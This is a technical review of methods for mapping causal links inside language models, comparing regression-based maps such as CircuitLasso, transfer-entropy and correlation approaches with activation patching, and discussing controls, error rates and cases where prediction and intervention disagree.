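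The choice of inputs may also have helped CircuitLasso. To make the comparison fair, Yin and colleagues gave it the same clean and corrupted inputs as EAP and EAP-IG. Those pairs had been designed to change what matters for the task, so CircuitLasso learned from deliberate changes to the input even though it did not intervene on any activation. The test therefore doesn't show how well it would recover a circuit from ordinary text, where many other things vary at once.

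EAP may have been at a disadvantage too. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, possibly because they had trained the models until they met the goals perfectly. They suggest that the small gradients may partly explain EAP's poor results in their earlier comparison, where the slower search method ACDC did significantly better than EAP and about as well as EAP-IG. Yin and colleagues did not include ACDC, so they compared regression with two approximations of patching, not with patching itself.

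### Can a method succeed by measuring variance?

Methods for finding causes have done well on simulated data for the wrong reason before. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) noticed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variance tends to grow from causes to effects in common simulations. For example, suppose A has variance 1, B equals A plus noise of variance 1, and C equals B plus noise of variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting them recovers the causal order.

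Reisach and colleagues used "varsortability" to measure how often this works. It is the share of causal paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. Sorting at random would give 0.5. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations, but only 0.57 in a real dataset of protein measurements from cells.

They then built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. On the simulated data, it matched leading methods that learn the whole graph by continuous optimisation. When the researchers rescaled every variable to have the same variance, the simple method did no better than a random order, and several of the leading methods became much worse. Changing the units of measurement can also put the variables in the wrong order, since recording A in units ten times smaller would raise its variance from 1 to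 100 and put it last.

Yin and colleagues reply that this problem does not affect CircuitLasso, because it never has to learn the order. They are right about the direction of links, but for the same reason, CircuitLasso's success is no evidence that recordings can reveal direction.

Variance could still help a method choose which links to report. If the parts outside a circuit hardly vary, a researcher could find many of the circuit's parts by picking those that vary most. CircuitLasso scales its sources to the same size before fitting, which reduces the advantage of more variable sources but cannot make a constant source useful. Comparing it with a simple baseline that links the most variable parts would show how much the regression adds.

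Yin and colleagues also call the map "conservative" because the penalty removes weak links, whether they are real or caused by an omitted variable. But a hidden common driver can produce a strong false link. In the earlier example where Z drives both X and Y, the false link from X to Y has a coefficient of 0.8, which would survive any penalty that kept most real links.

### Links between features

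Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small (32,768 per layer), using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They regressed each layer's features on the previous layer's, then used the last layer's features to predict the linguists' judgements.

This problem is much harder than the benchmark. There are nearly four times as many possible sources as sentences, so without a penalty, infinitely many combinations of coefficients could fit the data equally well. Hidden common drivers are also more likely, because the regressions condition on only one earlier layer and the SAEs do not perfectly reproduce the activations.

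To work out what a feature represents, the researchers looked at the words that activated it, then changed those words and checked whether the feature switched off. One feature had a value of 1.35 at "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry" and 0 when they replaced the word with "him". This is good evidence about what the feature responds to, but it does not test its links to other features.

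Some links on the resulting map connect features with similar meanings. For example, features for words ending in "-self" form a chain from layer 8 to layer 12. This chain is plausible, but it may not show any computation, because the residual stream carries information forward even when a layer does nothing with it.

Another link runs from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to a "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suggest that it arose because the two ideas often occur in the same sentence. Their example sentence shows how averaging over tokens can make this worse. The "-self" feature is active at "himself", and a hunger feature would be active at "hungry", two words later. Nothing computed at "hungry" can affect the earlier "himself", but averaging over the sentence discards the word order, so the two features appear together.

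They also describe a link from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 as apparently "anti-causal", since people usually get hungry before they eat. The link may still be correct, because a network could well use the word "eat" to infer that somebody was hungry.

### Testing the features but not the links

In the first of two tests of their feature map, Yin and colleagues silenced features in GPT-2 small itself and measured how well the circuit worked without the other features, and how well the model worked without the circuit. Their results were similar to those of SHIFT, a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues that selects features by intervention. This is causal evidence that the chosen features matter, but silencing a feature affects everything that depends on it, so the test cannot show which of the map's links are real.

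The second test removed links only by setting coefficients to zero in the regression model. This shows which links the regression's predictions depend on, but not whether GPT-2 uses them, and a false link could look just as important as a real one.

The final prediction was also weak. The regression correctly classified 72.8% of new sentences with the chosen penalty, and 69.1% with a penalty so strong that it nearly eliminated the coefficients. The features therefore added less than four percentage points, so it is hard to see the map as explaining how GPT-2 recognises an acceptable sentence. Yin and colleagues present this part of their work as a qualitative case study and do not claim that its patterns hold for larger models.

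In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) rely even more heavily on tests inside a fitted model. They took 64 features from a single layer of GPT-2 Medium and learned a graph of 226 to 260 links between them for each of three reasoning datasets. To evaluate a graph, they set a feature to zero and used the graph's coefficients to calculate how much other features would change. On average, zeroing features with many outgoing links had 5.7 times as much effect as zeroing random ones. Since the graph supplied both the features to test and the size of their effects, the result provides little evidence about GPT-2.

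None of these links can be a direct connection either, since all the features are in the same layer. Meherab and colleagues also learned the direction of the links from the data, by minimising squared error while penalising loops. Reisach and colleagues found that this kind of method could depend on variance.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

Yin and colleagues also tried CircuitLasso on a practical problem, predicting people's professions from the short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could learn to rely on gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

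The researchers fitted a sparse classifier to the SAE features of one layer, looked through the features with the largest coefficients, and set the gender-related ones to zero. They then either used the same classifier or trained a new one on the remaining features. The table gives the percentage of professions that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
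|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Linear probing | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

On both Gemma models, linear probing, which fits a simple classifier to a limited set of the same features, was far more accurate than CircuitLasso without retraining. Retraining raised CircuitLasso's accuracy by 17.6 points on the smaller Gemma model and 15.4 on the larger. Retrained CircuitLasso was the most accurate of these methods on all three models, but it beat retrained SHIFT by only about one point. It was also much faster than SHIFT, taking 107 seconds rather than 908 on the larger Gemma model, not counting the time people spent interpreting features.

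These results show that a regression can quickly find features worth removing. Because this version of CircuitLasso covers only one layer, the experiment can't test whether the regression finds real links between parts of a model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the single-layer version is equivalent to training a sparse linear classifier, and they describe the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness, not a test of multilayer circuits.

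A strong statistical association can be misleading even for choosing single features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Silencing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while silencing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

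For four pairs of models and SAEs, the paper used regression on one feature at a time to predict whether silencing it would raise or lower the model's score for the answer. These predictions had the right sign in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from gradients. The regressions used only each feature's value at the last token, so they predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens. CircuitLasso might do better because it averages over all tokens and fits many features together. Still, the result is a strong reason to check its coefficients by intervention.

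### Finding links from the weights

Researchers can read some connections from the model's weights instead of estimating them by regression. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) asked how many earlier components determine the activation of each feed-forward neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Each earlier component writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction, and each neuron reads from it with fixed weights. The dot product of the two shows how strongly the neuron responds to that component. Knittel and Pfister score each link as

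score = (dot product)² × variance of the earlier component's activation

The calculation first adjusts for the model's normalisation step. A component with a dot product of 2 and a variance of 0.25 scores 1, while one with a dot product of 0.5 and a variance of 1 scores 0.25. If the dot product is 0, the score is 0 however well the component predicts the neuron. A common driver therefore cannot create a false direct link, though it can in a regression.

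Calculating the score requires no intervention, and it does not forecast one activation from another. To test the score by intervention, Knittel and Pfister kept each neuron's highest-scoring components and replaced the contributions of all the others with their averages. With only 5% of components kept, they could still distinguish active from inactive neurons in most layers, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

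That test changed the input to one neuron at a time, without letting the change affect the rest of the model. A second test applied the masks to every feed-forward block at once and measured how well the model predicted text. Masking the lowest-scoring 25% of connections made little difference, while masking a random 25% made predictions noticeably worse. The scores lost most of their advantage over simply keeping the highest-variance components when only 5–10% of connections remained in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones and 15–25% in Qwen.

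These are stronger tests of links than Yin and colleagues' edge removal, because they alter the model's own computation. But they show only that the links in the mask are enough to preserve the neurons' activity, not that each one is necessary. Two components that always cancel out could both score highly even though removing the pair would change nothing. The scores also leave out how attention heads choose which tokens to read. There was no known circuit to check the results against.

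The study also suggests that links in a real model may be much denser than in InterpBench. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention outputs that could affect it directly, so keeping 10% still leaves more than 4,000. Knittel and Pfister regard such figures as upper limits, and only a fraction of those components are active on any one input. But the 16 main circuits on which CircuitLasso matched EAP-IG have only two to eight links each.

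## What have predictive maps of language models recovered, and how should they be checked?

For ordinary language models, researchers can check their maps only against partial evidence, such as circuits found by patching, connection strengths in the weights, and the damage caused by disabling parts. On this evidence, activation recordings can reveal groups of related heads and can reveal which parts matter a great deal to the model. There is much less evidence that they reveal individual links.

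### Heads that are active together

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues looked for structure among attention heads without choosing a task. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of varied text and recorded the size of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how closely the two sizes rose and fell together. They also calculated an adjusted version that first removes the part of each head's output size that the size of the residual stream predicts.

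These correlations compare activity at the same token and are symmetric between heads, so they can show which heads belong together, but not which comes first or which affects the other. In brain imaging, this kind of relationship is called functional connectivity.

Li and colleagues then used an algorithm to group heads that correlate more with each other than with the rest. They used two measures to compare these groups with the seven roles in the published name-completion circuit. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 1 if the groups match the roles exactly and 0 if a head's group gives no information about its role. Purity is the share of the circuit's 26 heads that fall in the most common group for their role.

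| | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Adjusted correlations | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same groups, roles shuffled (average) | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| GPT-2 small with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The match is partial but clearly better than chance. Shuffling the roles is the fairer comparison for NMI because, with only 26 heads and seven roles, some agreement arises by luck. The random-weight model scored even lower, probably because its heads barely formed groups.

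Purity is less informative, because an algorithm that put every head in one group would score 1. A score of 0.85 means that 22 of the 26 heads were in the most common group for their role, compared with about 17 after shuffling.

Depth may explain some of the match. The main name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and the heads that direct their attention are in layers 7 and 8. If heads at similar depths tend to behave alike, groups that reflected only depth would still partly match the roles. Shuffling the roles among all 26 heads doesn't rule this out, but comparing the results with groups based only on layer number would help.

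Li and colleagues also tested whether the correlations reflect a known feature of Llama-3.1-8B's architecture, in which sets of four heads in the same layer share some of their weights. The correlations did recover this structure, with an average strength of 0.360 between heads in the same set and 0.176 between heads in different sets of the same layer. But none of these correlations within a layer reflects one head affecting another, because two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other at the same token.

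### Do the correlations follow the weights?

Li and colleagues also used the model's weights alone to estimate how strongly each head could influence each later head. Like Knittel and Pfister, they checked how well the directions in which one part of the model writes match those from which a later part reads. Here, the later part is a head, which reads from those directions to form its queries, keys and values.

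If strongly connected heads also tend to be active together, these strengths should correlate with the activity measure across pairs of heads. Overall, the two were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients of −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the weights account for only about 0.6% of the variation in activity correlations.

Some differences by depth don't show in the overall figures. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.20 in both the middle and the last third of the layers. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, it was 0.40 in the first third and −0.07 in the last.

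A low correlation doesn't show that either measure is faulty. The weights show how much one head could affect another, but the connection may carry little on ordinary text. Heads' activity can also be correlated because they read the same input, and the adjusted measure removes only one number per token from that shared input. Feed-forward blocks, which Li and colleagues left out, can carry influence between heads too. Still, researchers can't substitute these correlations for the wiring.

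### Finding the parts that matter

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) take time order into account in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded the size of each head's output while a model wrote 100 tokens, then measured how much information the past activity of two heads gives about their later activity. They call this information redundant if either head provides it alone, and synergistic if it takes both. For example, you have to see both of two coins to know whether they landed the same way up.

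They then averaged each head's results across all its pairs and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. The middle layers were the most synergistic in models from several families. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not explain it.

The researchers then intervened on the models. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' outputs more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

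*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes this synergistic core as "causally necessary" for tasks that require combining information. The experiments show that these heads matter as a set. But most of them are in the middle layers, whereas the random heads used for comparison came from the whole model, so the result may partly reflect the importance of the middle layers. Random heads from those layers would have been a better comparison.

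Correlations can also pick out important neurons. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) mapped correlated neurons in five sizes of Qwen2.5 and disabled 1% of the neurons in a middle layer. Disabling the most connected neurons on the map reduced accuracy by between 45.4% and 69.8%, while disabling random neurons reduced it by less than 1%. Disabling the most active neurons also reduced accuracy less than disabling the most connected ones, so the map identified important neurons better than activity alone.

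These results are useful, and the interventions were on the models themselves, but they tested heads and neurons rather than the links between them. A head or neuron can have many connections on a map because it influences many others, or because it varies with some property of the text that many others also vary with. Disabling it could damage the model in either case.

### A toolkit for Granger tests between layers

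Mechanistic Validity, a set of interpretability tools, proposes a more direct search for links between heads. It treats layers as time and tests whether an earlier head improves the prediction of a later one beyond what the later head's past predicts, using the same-numbered head in the previous layer as that past. Its *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* recommends using such measures to identify candidate links with little compute, then patching the most promising ones.

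Its version of transfer entropy conditions on every other component that could influence the target. It repeats the estimate on many random subsamples of the data and keeps only links that appear often enough. Subsampling removes links that depend on a few unusual inputs, but not false links caused by a common driver. In the earlier example where Z drives both X and Y, the false link from X to Y would appear in almost every subsample.

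Conditioning on every earlier component would make the measure zero for every link, as conditioning on the whole residual stream does. Even if only heads are included, a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 132 earlier ones. The example command uses 40 prompts, so if each prompt provides one observation, a linear regression on 132 heads could fit the data perfectly by chance.

It is also unclear what the toolkit's script calculates, because the documentation describes the same file in several ways. According to *A07*, it estimates conditional mutual information. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* describes a measure of how changes to one component spread to later ones, which would be an intervention. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* gives two further options:

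- the average squared slope of the target with respect to the source, multiplied by the variance of the source
- the share of the target's variance that a regression on the source explains

The two scores can disagree. In the common-driver example, X has no effect on Y, so the slope and the first score are both 0. But the correlation between X and the later value of Y is 0.8, so the second score is 0.64. A researcher would need to read the code to know whether a high score is evidence of prediction or of causal effect.

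*C03*'s guidance on interpreting the scores is also too lenient. It treats high transfer entropy in one direction and low transfer entropy in the other as "genuine directed flow", but the common driver produced this same pattern. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity's *Information-Theoretic Evidence* is more careful, noting that a component can hold a lot of information about the answer without passing any of it on.

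The documentation explains how to run these instruments but reports no results from them. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the name-completion circuit relies on ablation, patching and the weights, and includes no Granger or transfer entropy evidence. The proposal to screen links this way is sensible, but the toolkit offers no evidence of how well it works.

### A causal graph of concepts

Meherab and colleagues did publish results for their Causal Concept Graphs, which link 64 features from one layer of GPT-2 Medium. For each of three reasoning datasets, they averaged the layer's activations over each of 300 questions and trained a sparse autoencoder to turn the averages into features. They then looked for a table of coefficients, W, that predicts each feature from the others. If C is the table of feature activations, the method minimises

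‖C − CW‖² + 0.02 × (sum of the absolute coefficients) + 0.05 × h(W)

The first two terms work like the lasso in CircuitLasso, and the third is the penalty on loops:

h(W) = trace of exp(W∘W) − 64

where W∘W contains the squared coefficients. With only two features, the last number would be 2. If the coefficient from the first to the second is 0.5 and the coefficient back is 0.4, h is about 0.04. If either coefficient is 0, there is no loop and h is 0. The penalty therefore pushes the method to choose one direction, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is right.

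The autoencoder can also create dependence between features that doesn't come from GPT-2. It keeps exactly 13 of its 256 features active for each question, so when one feature switches on, another has to switch off.

The intervention test set features to zero in these fitted equations, which changes each prediction by the feature's activation times its coefficient. If the activation is 2 and the coefficient is 0.3, the "effect" is 0.6, regardless of what would happen if the feature were set to zero in GPT-2 itself.

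The headline score of 5.65 is the average ratio of well-connected features' effects to random features' effects, with each ratio capped at 10. Many of the random features had no outgoing links, so their calculated effect was near zero and the ratio reached the cap. If this happened in half of the comparisons, an average ratio of only 1.3 in the rest would produce a score of 5.65. Meherab and colleagues say the cap makes their score a lower bound. They suggest choosing random features that have at least one link, which would make the comparison fairer.

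They also evaluated the graphs on the same questions they had used to build them. Similar scores from five random seeds show that the procedure is stable, but the same false link could appear with every seed.

### What can a map support?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's hierarchy to interpretability, which provides a useful standard for judging these claims. Its example is a model that refuses some requests. If activations in a layer predict refusals, a researcher can say that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim a causal effect under the tested conditions. That result doesn't show that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

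Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as going beyond that evidence. This estimate is rough because the study was a pilot and the result depends on how one reads words such as "encodes" and "mediates".

By this standard, the Causal Concept Graphs are evidence only of association, despite their name, and a map made with the Granger toolkit would be too.

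### How many reported links would be real?

Even a fairly accurate test can produce a mostly false map when real links are rare. Suppose 50 of GPT-2 small's 9,504 cross-layer pairs of attention heads are real links for some behaviour, and the test detects 80% of them, or 40. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test would also report about 473 of the other 9,454 pairs, so only 40 of the roughly 513 reported links would be real.

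The table shows how this changes with the accuracy of the test.

| False-positive rate | Real links detected | Real links reported | False links reported | Share of reported links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 40 | 2,836 | 1% |
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 473 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 40 | 9 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 25 | 9 | 73% |

The map is much more accurate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where about 40 of its 49 links are real. But a stricter test usually misses more real links, as the last row illustrates.

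These are actual error rates. Lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1% may not reduce errors by as much, because a stricter threshold does little to correct for common drivers.

The map's accuracy also depends on the number of real links, which depends on how large an effect has to be to count. If there were 500 real links, the same test at 5% would report 400 of them along with 450 false ones, so nearly half of the reported links would be real.

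A list that is only 8% correct would describe a circuit poorly, but it could still save work. If a researcher patched pairs at random, about one in 190 would be a real link, compared with one in 13 on the list of 513. Patching only the listed pairs would not find the 10 real links that the test missed.

### Checks before patching

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an earlier language model, with random weights. Some of the model's activations were still significantly correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative.

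A correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations. But the paper also describes harder cases, in which a result is well above chance and yet no larger than in a random network. It therefore recommends comparing results with several kinds of control. For a map of links, the most useful checks would be these:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pair a source's activations on one text with a target's on another | Links produced by chance or by the fitting method | Links produced by shared text |
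| Run the same analysis on a model with random weights | Patterns that don't depend on training | False links that appear only in trained models |
| Test links that the architecture rules out | Links produced by shared text or shared inputs | Real links that the method fails to find |
| Test the map's predictions on new texts | Links that fit only the original data | Common drivers present in both sets of texts |

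The random-weight control tests whether a pattern depends on what the model learned. It doesn't measure how often a method finds false causal links, because changing one head in a random network still changes later ones, so a link found there may be a real influence. Li and colleagues used the control for this purpose, alongside shuffled labels.

For the first check, the researcher should keep each text in its original order, because shuffling individual tokens would also destroy the patterns within each head's activity and could make the control too easy to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such controls can take little compute, since some need at most one extra forward pass.

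With B control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). For a single test, 20 runs are enough, because 1/21 is just under 5%. But dividing a 5% threshold equally among 9,504 pairs would require about 190,000 runs. A simpler approach is to record only the highest score among all the pairs in each control run. If no link exceeds chance, the highest score in the real data has a 1 in 21 probability of exceeding the highest scores from all 20 control runs. Any link that scores above all 20 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the number of pairs.

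The researcher should set aside whole documents for the test on new texts, because neighbouring tokens in the same document are too similar. Including a different kind of writing would also help. If a link between "New" and "York" comes from articles about New York, it should weaken in texts where "New" is usually followed by something else. A real link might also weaken if the model uses it only for place names, so weakening is a reason to examine the link more closely rather than reject it.

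*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits and a tool in which a language model looks for evidence of each item in a written explanation. This could show that a study left out a control, but it can't show whether a control that was included was a good one.

### Patching both reported and unreported links

After these checks, the researcher still has to patch the reported links in the model to see how many are false. The researcher also has to patch some unreported links to estimate how many real ones the method missed.

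A small random sample of the unreported links may not be enough to show how many are real. In the example with a 5% false-positive rate, 10 of the 8,991 unreported links are real, and a random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. The researcher could then conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the unreported links are real. That could still be as many as 90 links, more than the total number of real links in the example.

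It would be more efficient to test more of the links that narrowly missed the threshold or that a gradient method ranks highly, along with a random sample of the rest. A researcher who knows how likely each link was to be chosen for testing can weight the results and estimate the total number missed. Researchers should also compare reported and unreported links at similar depths, since otherwise a method might look good merely because it favours influential layers.

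The researcher should decide in advance which sentences to use and how large an effect counts as a link. In practice, researchers often look at results as they arrive, change the examples and search for exceptions, which can make ordinary confidence intervals misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, and even if earlier results influence which examples come next. The paper applied them to cases including circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. It found that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support and that results could depend on which interventions the researcher chose.

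A successful patch may not show that a component is necessary, so Joshi and colleagues recommend both denoising and noising. When a researcher scores a map against a published circuit, a link found only in the map is not always false, because there may be other routes to the same output. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, other researchers have found different sets of heads that reproduce the name-completion behaviour about as well.

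In GPT-2 small, a researcher could test every possible link instead of a sample. Path patching takes four forward passes per link, so testing all 9,504 would take about 38,000 passes for each pair of sentences, which is slow but feasible for such a small model. The results would replace the assumed error rates in the screening example with measured ones, at least for that behaviour, and show whether a Granger-style map finds links that faster gradient methods miss. The researcher could then apply the same settings to a larger model, where patching every link is impractical, and patch a sample there to see whether the error rates still hold.

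## Why do prediction and intervention disagree?

A researcher who patches the links on a predictive map will probably find that some have no effect, and will probably also find effects that the map left out. Both can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a network can hold information it doesn't use and can depend on activations that predict nothing in the recordings. But patching also introduces errors of its own, so it can't always show which links are real.

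### Information that the model does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on a task whose textbook solution has clear intermediate steps. The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is in base B. For example, 500 in base 6 is 2152, so the digit at position 1 (counting from 0 on the right) is 5. The formula is

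answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

In the example, 500/6 is about 83.3. Rounding down gives 83, and dividing 83 by 6 leaves a remainder of 5.

Three separately trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base not seen in training. The researchers then looked for the formula's intermediate steps using linear probes, which are regressions that predict a quantity from a model's activations. At the token that gives D, the probes recovered B^D perfectly (R² = 1.00) and the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly (0.96). Regressions on the raw values of N, B and D had R² values of only 0.25 and 0.50. The model therefore seemed to calculate the quotient at this token and pass it on to the answer positions.

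To test this, Darade and Thorat ran one question through the model but replaced the values that the answer positions read from the D token with those from another question. If the D token were passing on the quotient, a different N or B in the other question should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the model gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore use the D token to determine which digit to give, and information about N and B reaches them by other routes.

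The probes correctly detected the quotient, and patching correctly showed that the answer positions don't get it from that location. A Granger-style regression would probably have found a false link between the quotient and the answer, because N, B and D drive both. Probes could also decode the quotient fairly well from models with random weights, so part of their success didn't come from the model learning the task. Training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

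Darade and Thorat keep their conclusion narrow. They did not work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still calculate a quotient there.

Vision transformers trained to count objects show a similar mismatch. According to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the last layer that represent the objects. Patching those parts did not affect the model's answer, probably because no later layer can carry the information to the output.

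When an intervention has no effect, the researcher may have intervened in the wrong place. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, and the models still worked when researchers removed the directions that held it. But interventions on the queries and keys showed that this information helps determine where the next layer attends.

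An intervention can also be too weak or badly aimed to show anything. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to change a model's answers by pushing its layer-20 activations in a direction chosen with a probe. The researchers had planned to check the method at the position where the model gives its answer. It changed none of 400 answers there, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information. Without that check, they might have taken the result as evidence that the model doesn't use it.

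### Late layers that barely affect one another

Prediction may be especially misleading in the upper half of a large model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much the layers of Llama 3.1 70B depend on one another. They ran the model on ten school mathematics problems, then ran it again while skipping one layer, and compared what each later layer added to the residual stream:

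relative change = size of the change in what the layer adds / size of what it normally adds

If a layer normally adds a vector of length 10, and the skip changes it by a vector of length 2, the relative change is 0.2. The researchers recorded the largest value across all tokens and problems to avoid missing a layer that only occasionally depends on another.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model could greatly change later layers' contributions. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though those layers still mattered for predicting the next token. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens, the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the upper layers mostly make separate adjustments to the current prediction instead of building on one another's results.

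These results give a reason to distrust a predictive map here, though Csordás and colleagues did not compare the two. Suppose that layers 60 and 70 both raise the score of "Paris" when that word fits the text. Their outputs will rise and fall together because both layers read much the same information from the stream, and a regression could report a strong link between them. If skipping layer 60 hardly changed what layer 70 adds, the map would be wrong about that link, even though both layers belong to the mechanism that produces "Paris".

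### Two inputs that matter only together

The opposite disagreement occurs when one activation affects another but doesn't help predict it. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) illustrates this with the exclusive-or. X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. One step later, Z is 1 if X and Y differed and 0 otherwise.

Before we know anything about X or Y, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If we learn that X was 1, then Z is 0 or 1 depending on Y, which is still a fair coin toss. The uncertainty is still 1 bit, and

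TE(X→Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

If we already know Y, however, learning X tells us exactly what Z is:

TE(X→Z | Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The same calculations apply to Y, so each source gets credit for a full bit once we condition on the other, although Z contains only one bit in total. James and colleagues argue that this bit comes from the pair and that assigning it to either source is a mistake.

A search that tests one source at a time would miss both links. Linear Granger causality would miss them even after conditioning, because X and Y are each uncorrelated with Z and with each other, so a regression gives both a coefficient of zero. Adding the product of X and Y as a predictor lets the regression detect both links, since Z = X + Y − 2XY. But GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so including every product would require far more data.

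Exact cancellation like this depends on how the inputs are distributed. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, calculate what happens when X is still a fair coin but Y is 1 on 80% of tosses. X alone now provides 0.28 bits of information about Z, while Y alone still provides none. The rule connecting X and Y to Z has not changed, so two predictive maps may differ only because the researcher recorded activations on different texts.

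Less extreme versions of the problem are common among simple logical operations. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) examines all 16 ways of turning two bits into one. Testing one input at a time fails completely for the exclusive-or and its opposite, and gives partly wrong amounts for the other eight operations in which both inputs matter. For example, if Z is 1 only when X and Y are both 1, Z has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Each input alone provides 0.31 bits, leaving 0.19 bits that neither explains by itself.

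Intervention can also miss the exclusive-or. Flipping X always flips Z, but half the flips change Z from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0, so the average change is zero. Kořenek and colleagues note that a standard definition of the total causal effect also gives zero here, because Z remains a fair coin toss whatever value the researcher gives X. The effect appears only if the researcher holds Y fixed or averages the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction. A researcher who averages patching effects over many sentences could therefore overlook a head that raises the score in some and lowers it in others.

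### Copies and constants

Conditioning on other signals helps in the exclusive-or case, but it hides influences when two signals are identical, as in Ay and Polani's coin-toss example. Once the forecast includes one copy, adding the other doesn't improve it, so a fully conditioned map shows no link from either.

James and colleagues explain both cases using the redundant and synergistic information described earlier, along with unique information, which comes from only one source:

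- information from X alone = unique to X + redundant
- information from X given Y = unique to X + synergistic

Conditioning therefore removes redundant information and adds synergistic information. The exclusive-or is entirely synergistic, and the copies are entirely redundant. Comparing results with and without conditioning can help distinguish these cases, but it can't show which of two copies the target reads. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) notes that finding this out requires an intervention.

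A component can also matter without varying in the recordings. Suppose Y = C × X, and C equals 1 throughout the recorded text. A regression cannot find a link from C to Y because C never changes, yet setting C to 0 would make Y 0. Both results are correct, since Y depends on C even though C does not explain why Y is higher at one token than at another. In a language model, a feature for French text might stay at 0 throughout a recording of English, then affect many other features once the text switches to French.

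The table compares these cases.

| Case | Information from X alone | Information from X given the other source | Effect of changing only X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of X and Y | 0 bits | 1 bit | The target flips |
| Identical copies, and the target reads X | 1 bit | 0 bits | The target changes |
| Identical copies, and the target reads Y | 1 bit | 0 bits | None |
| X is constant, and the target depends on it | 0 bits | 0 bits | The target changes |

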